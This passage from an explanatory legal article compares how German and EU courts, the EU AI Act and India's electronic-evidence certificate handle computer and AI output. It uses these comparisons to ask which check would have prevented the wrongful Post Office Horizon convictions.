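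A German court would therefore probably not hold a separate hearing on whether to admit the payroll agent's report. It could read the report, appoint its own expert and give the accusation no weight. Professional judges normally have to explain their reasoning in writing, and a higher court can overturn a judgment if that reasoning has a gap. An American jury doesn't explain its verdict, which is one argument for screening the evidence it hears.

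Free evaluation depends on the judge noticing problems with the evidence. A judge who thinks computers are seldom wrong can give a printout full weight, and German courts deliberately do something like this with speed cameras. If an officer used an approved device correctly, the court may rely on the reading, less a standard tolerance, unless there are concrete signs of error. Unlike the English presumption, this rule applies to devices that an independent body has already tested. In 2020 Germany's Constitutional Court held that drivers may, in principle, obtain measurement data that is not in the case file, since they need it to look for signs of error. Arbuthnot told the Lords that, according to the minister's letter to him, German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. That description fits speed cameras well, but ordinary business software goes through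 no comparable approval.

European courts have set some limits on evidence that defendants cannot effectively challenge. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on messages that French police had taken from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, and shared with Germany. It held that a criminal court must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments also bind the United Kingdom, ruled on a similar problem in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data showed him using a messaging app. The European court found his trial unfair, partly because he had no genuine opportunity to challenge the data. The payroll agent's accusation would be vulnerable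 to the same argument if nobody had kept the agent's log.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools before any trial. Its high-risk category includes AI that police or prosecutors use "to evaluate the reliability of evidence" while investigating or prosecuting crimes. A program that assesses whether a witness's recording is genuine seems to fit, though the drafting history makes this less clear. The Commission's 2021 draft separately listed police deepfake detectors and tools that search large data sets for hidden patterns, but the final text omits both.

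The payroll agent looks much more like a tool for finding patterns than one for rating evidence. It might still be high-risk under the separate entry for profiling people during an investigation, if it compared the intruder's activity with each employee's habits. Unless a system profiles people, its provider can argue that it performs only a preparatory task and so is not high-risk. None of these police entries would apply if the company's own investigator ran the agent for a civil claim.

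The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Both the provider and the police force using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for criminal cases, which can take years, so a force that deleted its logs after six months could comply with the Act and have none to give the defence. The logs also do not have to include everything an expert would want in the record of automated steps, such as every abandoned run.

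The system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. The force must assign this oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which would give a judge at least a starting figure. The Act does not make evidence inadmissible when these rules are broken, but under free evaluation a court would presumably trust the output less.

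These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have longer to comply, and the Act gives those meant for public authorities until August 2, 2030. On this timetable, courts will see few logs before 2028 that were kept because of the Act.

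### India's certificate

India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, which replaced an 1872 evidence act on July 1, 2024, focuses on the record. Under section 63, a party offering a copy or printout of an electronic record must submit a certificate with it. The person in charge of the device or the relevant activity signs one part, and an expert signs the other. Both parts have a space for the record's hash and the algorithm that produced it. The form still lists the weaker SHA-1 and MD5 as options alongside SHA-256.

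The section also requires that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault did not affect the record's accuracy. This requirement resembles England's section 69 because the Indian provision derives from a 1968 English statute on civil evidence. In 2020, India's Supreme Court held under the previous act that the certificate is mandatory for a copy, but that an owner may instead bring the original device to court and testify.

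AI output fits India's certificate scheme badly. The statute describes a computer in regular use that people regularly feed information into, so a single run of an agent for a lawsuit may not qualify. If it does, the signatories vouch for the device and the copy, but the form has no space for the model's version, the prompt or an error rate. A valid certificate could therefore accompany a false accusation. Indian lawyers disagree about whether judges can fill this gap through the ordinary law on expert opinion or whether Parliament should add a separate rule. They also disagree about who counts as an "expert" for the second signature, which matters because India has few government-approved examiners of electronic evidence.

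### Which of these would have stopped Horizon?

| What is checked | Example | Effect on a false Horizon shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The witness | English Practice Directions | Helps only if an expert testifies, and tells the court about known faults |
| The laboratory | Forensic Science Regulator's code | None, because Horizon was a business system |
| The tool | EU AI Act | None, because Horizon followed rules that programmers wrote and was not AI |
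| The record | India's certificate | Little, because a wrong balance has a valid hash |
| The disputed result | Chakrabarti's March 2026 amendment | Strong, if the defendant challenges it |

Chakrabarti's amendment comes closest. Once a sub-postmaster disputed the balance, the prosecution would have had to satisfy the court that it was reliable, and the obvious question would have been which faults Fujitsu had recorded. The High Court established that Horizon was unreliable in much this way. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was sound to maintaining "that the earth is flat", after examining Fujitsu's error records with help from both sides' experts.

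But that challenge took about 550 claimants suing together, and a lone defendant could not have done it. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case, and Beamish puts the Post Office's own spending above £100 million. Under the amendment, courts automatically admit evidence that nobody challenges. Most people who were told that the computer showed a shortfall, and who did not know that others had the same problem, were poorly placed to challenge it. Baroness Kidron raised this in March when she asked how someone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system.

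The amendment would have needed to require the prosecution to hand over the list of known faults before the defendant entered a plea, whether or not she asked. Even that would have relied on the prosecutor being honest, and the Post Office had a poor record of honesty.

Requiring independent proof that money was missing would have been the check least dependent on anyone's honesty. At Dalmellington, this only required counting the cash deliveries. In the convictions that the Court of Appeal quashed in 2021, Horizon's data was essential and no other evidence showed an actual loss. Levitt's idea of a special rule for convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence would cover these cases if the rule required corroboration, not just closer scrutiny of the computer records.
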